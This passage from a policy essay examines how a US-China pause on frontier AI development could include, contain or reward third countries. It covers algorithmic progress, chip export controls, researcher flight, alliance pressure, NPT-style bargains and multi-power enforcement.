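MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. At that rate the run would cost about $5,000 after three years and little more than a dollar after five, which is implausible. The estimate comes from comparing the cheapest models to reach each level of ability over time, so it mostly describes how fast developers learn to copy what others have already done. During a pause, nobody would have built the dangerous system, so a third country would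 have to work out how to build it without an example. The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how quickly third countries would reach the level at which the leaders stopped than to how quickly they would go beyond it.

A research halt would slow the fall in cost partly by removing people. Scher guesses that losing the top 500 people would cut progress to a third of its present rate. If so, a threefold yearly fall in cost would become about 1.4-fold, and a drop that would have taken five years would take 15.

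Freezing the size of training runs should slow progress further, since Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growth in compute explains most of the measured progress. A third country with a fixed number of chips would miss those gains. It would also have no stronger models to learn from, and such models produce some of the best training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model trained on a larger one's output. It kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed only 3% of the compute. If nobody trains stronger models, this method soon reaches its limit.

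All of this assumes that third countries join the research halt. If French or Indian universities kept publishing better training methods, secret projects in the United States and China could use them. Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for "more than a few months". The United States and China would therefore have to seek other countries' help in limiting research almost as soon as the pause began.

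### Could a coalition contain the countries outside it?

MIRI argues that a pause can work even if some countries don't join, provided its members control the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also move their own chips into monitored data centres, so that outsiders could not rent them over the internet. Chips already outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete, leaving non-members with less useful hardware every year. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions first and use sabotage or force as a last resort.

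China's experience suggests that building a domestic chip industry is difficult. Despite years of enormous state investment, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A smaller country building the whole industry alone would do far worse. If China joined the coalition, non-members would also lose the only large supplier that might have defied the United States.

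MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little compute many years. On the figures above, it could take about five years if outsiders improved their methods threefold a year, and 15 at a third of that rate. Containment therefore gives alignment research more time but cannot replace it.

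Non-members could also help members cheat. A great power might move a secret project to a friendly country that had never agreed to inspections. Epoch AI's analysis of trade data is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia into China, and a government could use similar routes to send chips out. Members also need to watch every country outside the agreement, which is expensive at first because few members share the cost. MIRI suggests that the richest members pay for most of the early monitoring, so smaller countries can join cheaply later.

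### Would money and researchers simply leave?

This plan's weakest point is that investment and experts could move abroad. In questions reproduced by Marginal Revolution, Dean Ball asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and AI laboratories in other countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and semiconductor engineers.

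Democracies already have narrower tools. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese chips and AI and required investors to report others. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China. Many American engineers there stopped work within days, though they kept their passports. The draft treaty takes the same approach with what MIRI calls "do-not-assist" obligations. Citizens of member countries could travel freely but would risk arrest if they funded, taught or carried out banned research anywhere in the world. Those rules would restrict liberty less than Ball fears, though they would still make some scientific work a crime.

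The larger difficulty is that American law reaches only some of the people and money involved. A French researcher who leaves OpenAI for Paris is not bound by it unless France adopts the same rule, and a Gulf investment fund does not need American partners. Ball also asks whether the agreement should cover every country that could host large data centres, leaving out only places like Vanuatu. Given where researchers work, it should probably cover even more countries, because a valuable team can be based in a country with no large data centres.

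It is easier to keep a rich government from getting advanced chips than to keep a researcher from memorizing a training method and taking it abroad. The government cannot buy chips if nobody will sell them, and Barnett notes that new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan returned home with centrifuge designs from his work for a uranium-enrichment company in the Netherlands. The designs saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to buy parts secretly from foreign firms and did not test a bomb until 1998. An AI expert in a country with few chips would face similar delays, though they would shrink if he needed fewer chips.

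### Why allies are hard to coerce

Most of the relevant countries are American allies, and the United States has a mixed record of pressing them. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened their whole relationship. In 1988 American officials made Taiwan close the reactor central to its secret weapons programme. Both governments depended on the United States for protection, and each demand concerned a single facility.

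The Reagan administration had less success in 1982, when it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington gave up after about five months. A demand that allies give up frontier AI would resemble the pipeline dispute more closely, since it would affect a valuable industry in several rich democracies at once, and they could support one another in refusing.

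A recent American attempt to ration chips worldwide lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, 18 countries would have kept unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had almost none. All other countries would have faced complicated conditions, including Israel, India, and the two countries with the most AI researchers per head, Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

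Pressure also encourages countries to look for other suppliers. CNAS expects that traditional partners' growing unease about relying on American technology may increase demand for alternatives. Under a joint pause, they could not turn to China, so the pressure would be more effective but also more resented. Indian governments have long called the nuclear non-proliferation system "nuclear apartheid", and many countries might use similar language about two powers that built the best AI and then forbade everyone else to match it.

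### What could members offer?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members give up the right to build them and accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that about 40 countries are able to make nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. It attributes this partly to civilian assistance and protection by nuclear-armed allies.

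An AI pause could offer fairer terms than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the leading countries would stop too. But it would need a better record. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers, but a single government that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent.

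In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology may work better than paying countries to stop. Two rivals do research over many periods. Some discoveries cause accidents that harm both, and whoever reaches transformative AI first wins a large prize at the other's expense. If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stop, the laggard can take the money and resume. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The laggard foresees this and refuses. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its side of the bargain. The arrangement can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

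When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is large, the leader and a laggard can strike a bargain only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close. A European partnership a year or two behind might qualify, while a country with no prospect of reaching the frontier would have little to threaten the leader with. This condition comes from a model in which the leader continues its own research. During a pause, the leaders would also be giving something up, which should make it easier for third countries to accept the deal.

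The model also shows a problem with remote access, the safest way of sharing AI. Barnett recommends that governments sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer them remote access to data centres instead, which keeps the chips in a few places that inspectors can watch. MIRI would likewise let members use the coalition's clusters for beneficial purposes. But a country that gives up its own chips in return for remote access can no longer resume the race, which removes the leader's main reason to keep the access open. Abecassis and colleagues warn of this kind of dependency.

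Letting countries host data centres would give them something harder to take away. A Gulf state with approved clusters on its territory could seize them if the leading AI countries broke their promises. That possibility would make the promises more credible, but it would also make the pause less secure. The same risk arose when Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Hosts could accept permanent inspectors and chips that stop working without regular permission from several members, but they would then depend on others again.

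Countries such as Britain, France and India might value a vote on the draft treaty's executive council more than technology. The council would begin with only the United States and China but could admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. If every new member received a veto, decisions would become much harder. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of accepting a necessary change, independently of the others. Two governments would both agree 81% of the time, but all five members of a larger council would agree only 59% of the time, and all ten members of a still larger one 35%. Giving new members votes without vetoes would avoid this problem, though the larger countries might consider such votes worth little.

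The United States and China have so far used AI to compete for the same countries. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets soon after its release, and that Xi has called on China to help developing countries improve their technology. If the two governments kept competing for these countries during a pause, each might offer them more capable systems or overlook their violations. The two governments would have to agree on what they may offer other countries, as well as on what the pause prohibits.

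### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to give third countries a larger role before any pause exists. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

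The compact's guardrails don't limit what anyone may build, so it would not be a pause. But it could help prepare for one, because countries that had agreed to independent checks would find it easier to accept inspectors later. Burnham has offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute is also due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

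The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and most of the countries with strong research. It does not include Taiwan, Israel or the United Arab Emirates, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. It works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board, and the White House has already rejected anything resembling global governance. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law of its own, so it will be asking others to accept principles it has not yet written into law.

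### Enforcement among three or more strong powers

If inducements help third countries grow stronger, the parties will eventually have to enforce the pause among several great powers. Each power can then hope that another will do the work of stopping a violation, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. This problem doesn't arise with only two powers, because each knows that nobody else will stop a violation by the other.

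In an earlier example, a government lost 30 units by destroying a violator's data centres and prevented a disaster in which it would have lost 100. A government that knows it is the only one able to act will do so. If n governments could act, and each decides separately whether to leave the job to the others, the chance that none acts is 0.3 raised to the power n/(n − 1), which is 9% for two governments and 22% for five. The parties could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who must respond to which violation.

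Countries would also have to worry about violators working together. Forethought warns that if the United States could strike only some of Europe's data centres and China only the rest, China and Europe could start an intelligence explosion together and the United States would be unable to stop it. Three powers can form three such pairs, and five can form ten. To prevent this, each power could put its data centres within reach of all the others, but then any of them could destroy the data centres in an unrelated dispute.

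Involving more countries would have some advantages. Sanctions would do more damage if Europe, Japan and India joined them. A third country's intelligence service could supply independent evidence when the United States and China disagreed about a suspected violation. Inspectors from a country that neither side regarded as an enemy might also get into places that American or Chinese officials could not.

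The design of the pause affects how soon these problems arise. Under Plan A, the share of the world's compute held by countries other than the United States and China would grow from 12% to 45% by 2040, a larger share than either of those two would have. A freeze on chips would hold it near 12%, so the United States and China could enforce the pause by themselves for much longer. But the other countries would be agreeing to stay weak for as long as the pause lasted, and would probably demand a great deal in return.
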